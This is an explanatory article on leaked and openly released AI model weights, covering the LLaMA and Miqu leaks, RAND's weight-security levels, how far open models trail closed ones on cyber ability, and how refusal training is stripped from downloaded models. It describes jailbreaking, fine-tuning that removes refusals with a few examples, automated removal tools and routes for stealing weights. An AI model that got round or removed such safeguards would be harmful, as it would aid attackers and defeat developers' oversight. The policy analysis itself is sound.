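# Leaked and openly released AI model weights, and the call for guardrails before release

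## Model weights, open release and safeguards

A large AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a file of numbers called weights, which are set during training and determine how the model responds to any input. Some developers keep their models closed, storing the weights on their own servers and letting outsiders use the model only through a website or a paid API. Others release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and change. Weights can also leak, as those of Meta's LLaMA did in 2023. Once weights have been released or leaked, the developer can no longer see what people do with the model or take it back. Some researchers, advocacy groups and AI companies therefore want safeguards in place before weights are released, while others argue that restricting open models would do more harm than the models themselves.

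### What weights are, and what it takes to run them

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts them into numbers, passes these through many layers of multiplication and addition with the weights, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation. During training, the developer's computers do this over trillions of tokens and adjust the weights slightly each time to make the right next token more probable. What the model learns, from grammar to chemistry, is stored in the weights. The NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, noted in its 2024 report on open models that training data, architecture and training procedure also affect performance. But someone who only wants to use a finished model needs just the weights and a fairly short program to run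 them.

That person also needs a computer with enough memory. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, or 405 gigabytes at 8 bits, with some loss of precision. An Nvidia H100, a data-centre processor that then cost about $25,000, holds 80 gigabytes. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates that the model needs at least eleven H100s at 16 bits, and a twelfth for the longest inputs, or eight at 8 bits. The processors alone cost $200,000 to $300,000, although anyone can rent them from a cloud company instead. A small model with 8 billion weights, trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, runs on a personal computer.

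These figures date from early 2025, and small models have kept improving. *Open-weight models*, a running collection of findings by the research institute Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 estimate that models which fit on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models (the most capable of the day) within a year or less. Hardware therefore keeps most people from running the largest open models at home for a while, but it is a much weaker obstacle to a company, a well-funded criminal group or a state. The NTIA noted that people tend to run very large models in commercial data centres, where a legal demand to take a model down is easier to enforce than on a private machine.

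Anyone who has a model's weights can also change them, usually by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of data, such as text in a language that the original training neglected. Fine-tuning takes far fewer resources than training from scratch, but it can still require a lot of memory. By Solaiman and colleagues' figures, adjusting every weight of Llama 3.1 405B takes 3.25 terabytes of memory, about four times what running it takes. Lighter methods, which train only a small set of values, need fewer resources but lose some quality. Users can also alter a model without new data by storing its weights less precisely to compress it, removing some of the weights, or merging several models into one. Fine-tuning can teach a model Taiwanese usage or hospital terminology, and it can equally train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

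### Degrees of access

Access to a model can range from secret to fully public. A developer may use a model only internally. Epoch AI, for instance, tracks Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician and marks it as unreleased. More often, the developer runs the model on its own servers, and users send it text and receive only the answer. The developer may open this service to anyone with an account or limit it to selected users. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) describe how in April 2026 their company, Anthropic, gave only trusted cyber defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model able to build complete cyberattacks on its own.

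A developer may go further and give the weights to approved researchers, who can then study the model's internal workings. Because a copy of the weights works as well as the original, the developer's control then depends on the recipients' good faith and security. If the developer publishes the weights, it loses even that limited control. Many developers attach a licence to public weights, so Epoch AI separates unrestricted open models, such as Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from those with restricted use, such as Google's Gemma 4. A licence gives the developer grounds to sue but doesn't prevent anyone from running the model, and the NTIA observed that such terms can be hard to enforce.

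In a full open source release, the developer publishes the training data and code as well as the weights, though "open source" is often used loosely for any downloadable model. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* explains that weights let people run a model, whereas data and code let them build a similar one. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* adds that developers of the more common open-weight models keep the data and code secret. This secrecy is a real loss for outside scrutiny, but it makes little difference to control, which developers give up when they release the weights.

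In staged release, developers move through these arrangements in order, watching for trouble at each step before widening access further. Staging works because the early steps are reversible. A company can close an account or shut down a service, but deleting public weights from Hugging Face, the best-known site for downloading models, doesn't remove the copies people have already made.

### Built-in and service-level safeguards

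Safeguards, or guardrails, are measures meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Built-in safeguards are part of the weights. The main one is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline certain requests. Service-level safeguards surround a hosted model and include filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring of use, and bans on abusive users. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) pointed out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that all service-level safeguards depend on control over access. Refusal training remains in released or leaked weights, but people who have the weights can often reverse it easily.

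Suppose someone asks a model for a program that exploits a known flaw in a hospital's server software to break into patient records. On a well-protected hosted service, this person first needs an account, which ties the request to a login. A classifier (a smaller model trained to recognise dangerous requests) on the company's servers may then block the request before the main model processes it. If the request gets through, the main model should decline because of its refusal training. If it answers anyway, another classifier can inspect the answer before it leaves the server. The company can also keep records, and its monitoring may detect a series of requests that looked innocent one at a time. Staff can then close the account and tighten the filters for all users.

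When someone types a request into a downloaded model, the text goes to a local or rented processor. There is no account, filter or record unless the user sets one up, so the only check is the model's training to refuse requests. If the model refuses, nobody else is alerted, and the user can try again or alter the weights. In AISI's tests of recent open models, safeguards were hardly an obstacle. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past these refusals with little extra effort.

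Open and closed models differ less when a company offers an open model through its own service. The company can add filters and monitoring, and if it does this well, its users face much the same checks as users of a closed model. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports on a joint paper in which Microsoft and NVIDIA warn businesses that this work now falls to them, since open models often arrive as bare files. But these checks apply only to customers of that service. Microsoft and NVIDIA write that safeguards run by the original provider "are no longer universally enforceable".

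Hosted models are also far from secure. Users get forbidden answers from them with carefully worded prompts, a practice known as jailbreaking, and the NTIA noted that some services let customers weaken a closed model's refusals by fine-tuning it. However, the developer of a closed model can respond by fixing the weakness, banning the user or withdrawing the model, none of which is possible for copies of an open model already in circulation.

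There is disagreement about whether a developer can responsibly make a capable model public, and what it must do first. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (2025), Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel objected that release decisions rested solely on each developer's judgement, with no shared standard, and called for stronger safeguards and clear thresholds for release. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, rejects the premise that open models are inherently dangerous and considers government restriction the greater risk. AISI's position is somewhere between the two. It holds that no current approach guarantees safety, but that combining several could meaningfully reduce the risk. Much of the dispute depends on what "capable" means, which is usually judged by the gap between the best open models and the best closed ones.

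### How far open models trail closed ones

Recent estimates of how far open models trail closed ones run from about two months to a little over seven. For most of them, the analyst takes an open model's test score, finds when a closed model first reached it, and counts the time between the two releases. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives an example. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and its score matched one that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. No better open model had appeared by 3 December, so the gap had grown by a day each day, to 93 days.

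The choice of tests matters more than the method of counting. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of general capability. AISI tested only cyber skills. It gave the models 70 separate tasks, from exercises for technically minded beginners to problems for experts, and had them attack simulated company networks, one of which requires 32 steps to take over and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has compared one open model with closed ones both overall and on cyber skills. Epoch AI later built a cyber index too, which is the basis of Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

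| Source and date | Subject | Open model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | Average of the leaders | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average of the leaders since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 months on separate tasks, nearly 7 on simulated networks |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months on separate tasks, over 7 on simulated networks |
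| CAISI, 2026 | General and cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months overall, about 4 on cyber (counted from release months) |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo | 175 days at release |

AISI summed up its results as a lag of 4 to 7 months, which slightly understates DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag. On the 32-step network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best closed model of its time. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has fewer networks than tasks.

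It is harder to tell whether the gap is closing. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released in the first nine months of 2025, so the gap has narrowed on its tests. Epoch AI's general figure rose from three months to four. Raschka's older cases show no clear trend, with gaps of 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

Such figures may also understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. However, private tests often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may serve degraded versions that perform worse. AISI made no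 special effort to get the best out of the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. The evidence supports only a rough estimate of the gap, at some months and probably less than a year.

### Why a few months matter when release is permanent

AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as time to prepare. When a dangerous ability first appears in a closed model, the developer can restrict it and defenders can use it. Once an open model catches up, everyone has the ability without service-level safeguards, and nobody can reverse the change. Mythos Preview is the best example so far. According to Fasano and colleagues, the defenders who received early access found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months after the announcement, Anthropic judged that GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, was also strong at building complete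 attacks. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so its judgment alone is not conclusive, but Barry's independent estimate of the lag for the same model is only a month or two longer. Five months gives hospitals, utilities and small firms little time to install repairs, even for flaws that have already been found.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. If open models reach the same general level some months later, safeguards that depend on a company controlling its service protect the public for only about that long, unless the open models lack the dangerous knowledge or the developer has found another lasting protection.

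The ability also tends to get cheaper as it spreads. At the prices AISI used, one long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro was also the weakest of these models on that test, so the costs are not directly comparable, but an attacker may accept a weaker model that allows about seventy attempts for the price of one with Claude.

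The lag can also be an argument for release, since an open model that trails by months seldom has an ability that no closed model had before. But this argument leaves out the service-level safeguards around the closed model, and it depends on someone knowing what the open model can do before release. The NTIA doubted that this knowledge would come in time. Most research on what models can do studies models already released, so evidence strong enough to justify withholding weights might arrive only after publication, whereas the developer of a closed model can still act on a danger discovered late.

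## How weights become public

The developer of a closed model can deal with a danger discovered late only while nobody else has the weights. Someone with authorized access may leak them, a thief may steal them, or the developer may publish them deliberately. People who download the weights get the same model in each case, but a leak or theft can happen before the developer has finished testing, while a developer that chooses to publish can test the model first. Meta's LLaMA became public through a leak, and less than five months later Meta deliberately released its successor.

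### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023. It came in four sizes, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights, and matched or beat much larger models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 on benchmarks, as CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported. At the time, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI did not share their newest weights, but Meta gave LLaMA's to researchers who applied for them, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. It promised to consider applicants from universities, governments, civil society and industry laboratories case by case.

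This arrangement lasted a week. On Friday 3 March, someone uploaded the weights as a torrent, a download shared directly between users without a central server, and a link appeared on the message board 4chan. The same day, a user proposed adding the link to Meta's LLaMA page on GitHub, a site for sharing code. By 4 March there were copies on Hugging Face. Matthew Di Ferrante, an AI researcher, compared the leaked version with the one Meta had distributed and found them identical, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Meta said only that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process". It did not say whether the uploader was an approved researcher or had got the files from one.

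Meta then tried to have the copies removed. On 6 March it sent takedown requests to Hugging Face, which complied. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* quoted a notice that called one copy an unauthorised distribution and a copyright infringement, and reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, had warned users against uploading the weights. On 20 March Meta filed a copyright notice against a GitHub repository that contained only a script for downloading LLaMA from elsewhere, and GitHub complied the next day. Such requests work against companies that host files, but no company hosted the torrent, and anyone who had finished the download could keep sharing it.

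Meta stood by its approach, and Fortune (2023) reported that the company would continue its open research. Outsiders drew different lessons from the leak. Shawn Presser, an engineer who had written instructions for downloading the leaked files, thought Meta should have released the model without restrictions. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued that nobody knew everything these models could do, so each additional model in circulation made it more likely that someone would find a dangerous ability. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told CyberScoop that LLaMA was now "in the worst place of all", still fairly closed to the general public but available to every malicious actor who looked for it. His point is hard to dispute, because the lack of a licence kept law-abiding companies from building products on the leaked weights but didn't stop fraudsters from using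 them.

### The senators' letter and Meta's move to open release

On 6 June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the chair and ranking member of a subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In the letter (US Senate, 2023), they put "leak" in quotation marks and argued that Meta should have expected the weights to spread widely, given how lightly it had protected them. They complained that Meta appeared not to have meaningfully assessed the risk beforehand, and that its documentation contained little about safety apart from measurements of bias.

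The senators also objected that LLaMA complied with requests that ChatGPT refused, such as writing a note in which someone pretends to be a person's son and asks for money. The comparison was fair as a warning about misuse, but LLaMA was a base model. Meta had trained it to continue text and had not fine-tuned it to behave as an assistant, so it had no refusal training to remove. The public's only protection was Meta's control over who received the weights, which failed within a week.

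Blumenthal and Hawley asked Meta to explain by 15 June how many researchers it had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had assessed what would happen if the weights spread further. They also asked whether Meta had considered letting researchers use the model through an API or in a restricted environment on its own computers. The main weakness of the release was that it gave researchers their own copies of the weights, which many of them did not need for their work. Those studying the model's internal workings, however, would have needed much closer access than an ordinary API provides.

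In their letter, the senators also acknowledged that open access allows some research that closed systems don't, and they warned against leaving AI to a few large companies. Even so, VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that experts saw the letter as a threat to open-source AI at a time when Congress was prioritizing AI regulation. Zuckerberg declined to comment but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science.

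Later that month, VentureBeat reported that Meta was working on making LLaMA available for commercial use. On 18 July 2023, six weeks after the letter, Meta and Microsoft announced Llama 2 in versions of 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. Meta published the weights under a licence that permitted many commercial uses and prohibited others. It also released chat versions fine-tuned using people's ratings of answers for helpfulness and safety. It kept releasing weights, up to Llama 4 in April 2025. The leak may have hastened this change but probably didn't cause it, since the senators noted that Meta's chief AI scientist had called open models key to the company's commercial success.

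### A leak through a customer

Businesses sometimes receive weights too, so that they can run a model on their own computers. On about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. Other users noticed that its score on one benchmark approached GPT-4's, then the leading model, and that it used the same prompt format as models from Mistral, a French AI company. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, soon confirmed the connection. He blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers", VentureBeat reported.

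According to Mensch, the model was an old one that Mistral had built by retraining Llama 2 to start work quickly with a few customers. The leaked copy was compressed and carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a developer recognise its own model or trace a copy but doesn't stop anyone from running it. Another user soon posted a version in an uncompressed format. Mensch left a comment on the Hugging Face page suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", but didn't demand a takedown.

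The leak apparently did Mistral little harm, because the model was already out of date and the company was publishing other weights anyway. A company with a more dangerous model would have had no better remedy. In both cases, the developer had prepared the model for a small group, and one person made it public. Testing and documentation that are good enough for selected researchers or a contracted business may not be good enough for the public.

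### Theft and RAND's security levels

The first well-known theft of model weights occurred in October 2022, when an intruder broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, a small company that sells a service for generating stories and pictures. Its image models then spread by torrent. The company turned to takedown notices, as Meta later did. GitHub's public archive of such notices (GitHub, 2022) includes one concerning NovelAI, dated 30 November. Before disabling anything, GitHub contacted the owners of some or all of the affected repositories so that they could make changes, and told them how to contest the notice. This process is reasonable for people accused of infringement, but it is slow compared with how fast files spread.

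The most detailed study of how to prevent such thefts is *Securing AI Model Weights*, in which RAND (2024), a US research organisation, drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. Its authors identified 38 ways of attacking a developer and sorted them into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code on the developer's machines
- stealing or misusing passwords and other credentials
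- breaking the access control system
- getting around the security system, for example through a forgotten copy of the weights
- attacks specific to AI, such as tampering with machine-learning software
- eavesdropping and reaching isolated networks
- physical access, from planted devices to an armed break-in
- attacks through suppliers
- bribing, blackmailing or planting employees

The vast majority of these attacks have been used in real cases, mainly against targets other than AI companies. For each attack, experts rated from 1 to 5 how likely each of five classes of attacker would be to succeed in a single operation against an average technology company with ordinary defences. The scores are rough averages of their opinions. Experts mostly agreed about weaker attackers but differed much more about states, whose best operations seldom become public. Eight of the attacks were probably feasible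 only for leading state-backed groups, so a company that prepares only for criminals may never have considered them.

RAND defined five security levels, one for each class of attacker. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, commercial security software |
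| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, never on staff laptops; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through software that makes copying hard; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
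| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights stored on a fully isolated network; eight independent layers |

The step from SL2 to SL3 matters most for leaks like those of LLaMA and Miqu, because SL2 offers no defence against insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a company at that level. SL5 is meant to defend against operations that might employ the equivalent of 1,000 specialists for years, with a budget of up to $1 billion and the help of a state's intelligence services. RAND says only that a system meeting every SL5 requirement "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" such operations.

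Large models are easier to defend because they take longer to copy. If hardware limited the data leaving a storage system to one megabyte per second, copying the 810 gigabytes of Llama 3.1 405B would take more than nine days, during which the security team might notice. Copying a model with 8 billion weights, which takes up about 16 gigabytes, would take about four and a half hours. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such limits. Some thought they would be very useful and have almost no side effects, while others thought they would fail to stop thieves and would badly disrupt legitimate work.

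The experts also disagreed about how many employees should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, and others thought this limit unnecessary or unworkable. Their opinions varied even more on SL5. Some believed SL3 would stop everyone, while others believed nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND itself concluded in 2024 that no developer could yet achieve SL5. A company has to connect its model to the internet to sell access to it, and RAND judged that no combination of existing products could defend a connected system against a determined and capable state.

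### Security and reported breaches in 2025 and 2026

Little is publicly known about which level developers have reached since then. In July 2026, RAND extended its framework to algorithmic insights, the unpublished research ideas behind a model, and remarked that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures required at the lower levels. This is a guess, and it covers only basic precautions, not resistance to states. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, still describes protecting weights from the strongest attackers as one of the hardest problems in AI security.

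Work on SL5 has become more concrete. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) draws on US government rules for rooms that hold classified information and for equipment that gives off readable signals. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes buildings designed only for running trained models, with links that carry data in one direction. The drawbacks are limited connectivity and fixed software. The facilities in both plans still need to be built and tested.

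Anthropic paused the main training of a new top-tier model for more than a month to strengthen its protection against theft, according to its filing for a stock market listing. The Bulgarian site Taralej relayed this from Reuters in *Anthropic повече от месец е спряла обучението на нов модел*. A delay that long sets back a company in close competition with others, so it suggests that Anthropic took the risk seriously and didn't consider its existing security good enough for that model.

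There is no publicly confirmed leak or theft of a frontier developer's closed weights in 2025 or 2026. Several incidents sound similar but involved something else:

- **Access to models.** In May 2025, KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had left a key on GitHub that for two months could have let anyone send requests to the company's private models. In 2026 a group reportedly gained access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor. Gizmodo quoted Anthropic as saying that it was investigating.
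- **Documents.** In March 2026 a wrongly configured publishing system at Anthropic exposed nearly 3,000 internal files, including draft announcements of Claude Mythos, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026).
- **Software.** The same month, Anthropic accidentally published about 500,000 lines of the code of Claude Code, its programming tool, as recorded in OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). This code is separate from the weights of the models that the tool uses.

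The incidents show ordinary mistakes at companies whose weights are valuable. A similar mistake in a system that stores weights would be much worse, because a company can't disable stolen weights the way it can cut off stolen access.

The lack of confirmed thefts is only weak evidence that none has happened. RAND's national security interviewees said the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, and skilled intruders often stay undetected for years. A state that had stolen a model would also have good reason to use it secretly, whereas the leakers of LLaMA and Miqu publicized their leaks.

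A competitor can also copy much of what a model does without taking its weights, by training another model on its answers. This technique, called distillation, is common and legitimate, but Anthropic has accused at least seven Chinese laboratories of secretly using it on Claude. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone, some of them through more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. These figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses.

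If the accusation is right, distillation can pass abilities from closed models to open ones even when the closed weights stay secure. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu, all accused by Anthropic, publish the weights of leading models, so anyone could download a model with abilities learned from Claude. The copy is imperfect, because the new model has its own weights and learns only from the answers it receives. The original developer can also defend against copying while it is happening. Anthropic reported that Zhipu first tried to copy the cyber skills of its Fable model, found the defences too difficult, and turned to the older Opus 4.6.

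### Deliberate release

When a developer publishes weights on purpose, its own management usually makes the decision. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel's complaint that there is no shared standard applies to both the choice to release and the testing beforehand. A company may also decide against release. In April 2025 Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth, a model of about two trillion weights, alongside two smaller models, but never published Behemoth's weights.

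Deliberate release is the only route that lets a developer finish its tests before anyone outside has the weights. A thief might take the weights from training or research systems, where RAND says they also need protection, before the developer has measured the model's abilities or trained it to refuse anything. A developer preparing a release can choose the date, postpone it after a bad result, or widen access gradually, as Zhipu did with GLM-5.3. This control helps only if the developer uses it. Meta fully controlled the timing of LLaMA's first release, yet the senators found hardly any sign that it had considered what would happen if the weights spread.

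After an open release, a developer can do somewhat more than one whose weights leaked. It can publish corrected versions, warn users of a fault through an official page, and enforce its licence against companies that want to stay within the law. Many users will switch to a better version, but people who plan to misuse the model have the most reason to keep the old one.

### Planning for the weights to get out

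If a developer's security may fail, the developer should plan for outsiders getting the weights of its closed model. RAND left such planning outside its study but listed it among the important parts of AI security, and several of its findings support the idea. The methods of attack are so varied that strength in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another. A low risk from each attacker can also add up to a high risk overall. In a hypothetical case where ten groups each have an independent 5 percent chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 40 percent.

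Someone who stole a model's weights would need little else to run it. RAND put the cost of running a frontier model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief would also need to know the model's design, but might be able to work it out from the weights. *AI Security Priorities* points out that the thief could then remove the built-in safeguards and distribute the modified model widely.

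Keeping weights private still makes a model considerably safer, even though they can be stolen. Publishing weights makes them available to everyone, whereas theft may never happen, and a spy agency that steals them may keep them to itself. Safeguards built into the developer's service also keep working while the weights remain private. For most criminals, a model held secretly by a foreign state is as hard to get as one held by its developer. But the state could still do great damage with the model, and another thief might steal its copy.

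The surest protection against stolen weights is to build a model without the dangerous ability, but this also denies that ability to trusted users. To offer Mythos Preview to defenders, Anthropic had to build a model that would be dangerous in the wrong hands. A developer that wants such a model can still test what a thief could do with it, keep few copies, and agree in advance whom to warn if one goes missing. It also needs security in place before training begins, because there is something to steal as soon as the model starts to learn.

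## Why safeguards do not survive once weights are public

A downloaded model doesn't include the safeguards built into its developer's own service. Some developers publish a filter along with the weights, and a business may well choose to use it. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone running the model can easily disable such tools. Refusal training is retained in the downloaded weights, but people can remove it within minutes, and the developer can't restore it in their copies.

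### Why refusals are easy to remove

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and by far the longest stage of training. That knowledge includes some chemistry, biology and programming that a criminal could use. Refusal training comes later, in a much shorter stage where the developer trains the model on examples of how an assistant should respond. The model learns when to withhold an answer, but the knowledge behind the answer mostly stays in the weights. Casper and colleagues note that this knowledge is hard even for developers to remove.

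Late in training, developers train a model to refuse harmful requests. Someone who wants a harmful answer about chemistry from a public model only has to change the weights enough to undo that training, without teaching the model any chemistry.

Safeguards can also weaken by accident. According to Casper and colleagues, even fine-tuning for harmless purposes can bring out harmful behaviour in a fairly safe model. A hospital that trains an open model on its own terminology may end up with one that refuses fewer harmful requests, and it won't know unless it repeats the safety tests.

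Casper and colleagues write that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough further training on enough data. A developer can at best make this slower and more expensive, which is the aim of tamper-resistant training.

### What removal costs

In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and found that as few as ten examples could compromise a model's safety training. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that this cost less than $0.20 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. According to the same paper, AISI found in 2025 that techniques meant to prevent tampering were still inadequate, and that safeguards could be removed in minutes with a few dozen examples.

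The researchers who ran these experiments knew how to fine-tune a model, but free software has since automated the job. In May 2026, the Financial Times tested one such program with Alice, an AI safety company. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, the Irish Times' reprint of the article, reports that the Financial Times removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware. The modified model then answered questions that the original had refused, including one about the lethal dose of a poison. A modified version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about a chemical attack on a crowd, produced code for stealing credit card details and wrote stories describing child sexual abuse.

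Alice sells safety testing to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but the newspaper carried out the ten-minute removal itself. The test shows that the models stopped refusing, but not that their answers about weapons were accurate or would help an attacker more than a web search would. This limitation doesn't apply to the abuse stories, which are harmful in themselves.

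Google didn't dispute the result. It called the removal of refusals "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and said that it evaluates its open models rigorously before launch. Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company said that it assesses models before release and withholds any that pose a catastrophic risk unless it finds sufficient protection. These checks are realistic only if the companies test the models with the refusals removed, since some people will use them that way.

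The main change since 2023 is who can remove the safeguards. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that removal used to take "a more informed and persistent actor" and is now much easier for the average person. Noam Schwartz, Alice's chief executive, made the same point in *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a story by the US broadcaster NPR carried by WXXI News. He said the work once required a senior employee of a leading laboratory but can now be done on a laptop costing about $400. Although a laptop like that can hold only a small model, its price is far below the millions of dollars AI companies have spent on these safeguards.

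Some modified models also encourage dangerous ideas. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, told NPR that some of them cheerfully praised a user's idea of building a bomb. He worries about the effect on someone with no other company. Hunter was describing demonstrations and gave no measure of how often this happens.

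### How copies multiply

Most people who want a model without safeguards never have to remove them, because someone else has already done so and uploaded the modified copy. The developer of the program that the Financial Times used said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Other users can then compress a modified copy to fit a home computer, merge it with another model or fine-tune it further, and post the result under a new name.

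After a few such steps, it can be hard to tell where a model came from. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of how criminals use uncensored models, describes the difficulty of finding these models among the huge number on sites like Hugging Face. To find them, the study mapped how models were related, such as which ones people had made by fine-tuning, merging or compressing others. Casper and colleagues add that each contributor in a long chain has a chance to introduce harmful behaviour, and that having many contributors makes it harder to determine who is accountable when something goes wrong, especially if they live in different countries.

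In May 2026, NPR found over 6,000 models on Hugging Face from which people had removed refusals with one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports more than 6,500 in July, counting three labels that all mean a model's safeguards are gone. The two counts cover different sets of models, so we can infer little from them about growth between May and July. The rise since 2024 is much too large to dismiss as a difference in counting, although some of it may reflect the growth of Hugging Face itself.

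The labelled copies make up about one in 450 of the models on the platform, which AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) puts at over 2.9 million in July. Counting labels misses modified models whose uploaders didn't label them, and it can count one model several times if users post it in several formats. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), based on 8,608 repositories (the folders in which Hugging Face keeps models), also found a growing number of models altered to get around safeguards. A single good copy of a capable model can serve everyone who wants one, so the number of copies matters less than it may seem.

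Downloads would be a better measure of use, but the figures are weak. The program's author told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. Both numbers are his own. The number of downloads also isn't the number of users, because one person may download a model many times and automated systems download models too.

Nobody can tell what most of these copies are used for, because they run on private machines without an internet connection. Some uses are legitimate. Schwartz mentioned cybersecurity research and catching criminals, and Hunter said that police might simulate a terrorist attack with a modified model. Other people are tired of chatbots that refuse innocent requests. The program's author objects on principle to a few companies deciding what is acceptable. These motives explain why thousands of people openly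 publish and download such models, and they make it harder for a hosting platform to treat every copy as a threat.

### What hosting platforms forbid and leave up

Hosting platforms can't control copies on private machines, but they decide what is easy to find. Hugging Face lets anyone download most of its models without an account, and any member can publish one. Its head of public policy, Irene Solaiman, has acknowledged that the platform has to be permissive towards contributors, according to Clubic's *Hugging Face : les cyberattaques pourraient menacer les IA open source*. She fears that repeated cyberattacks will force open platforms to restrict access. They might let only verified members publish models, which would shut out some independent researchers and hobbyists.

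Hugging Face bans illegal content and all sexual material involving minors, according to *Hugging Face Content Policy* (2026), a record kept by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. Before uploading a model, users must also take "appropriate steps" to minimise the risk that it could generate child abuse or pro-terror material. Hugging Face introduced this duty after Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, raised concerns. In November 2025, eSafety warned that it could take action if the company failed to enforce its new terms.

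Hugging Face can disable a model and suspend or close the uploader's account. Its policy, as ConductAtlas recorded it, also prohibits content that attempts to "transmit or generate malicious code". It isn't clear whether this covers only models built for that purpose or also general-purpose models that will write malware if asked, which could bring the total into the thousands.

On 11 November 2026, Stokel-Walker reported that Hugging Face had removed a model marketed for cyberattacks but still hosted many models whose labels advertised their lack of safeguards. He questioned how the platform was following its own policy on uncensored models, and thought Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face made the matter more urgent. George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, told him such models were "certainly problematic".

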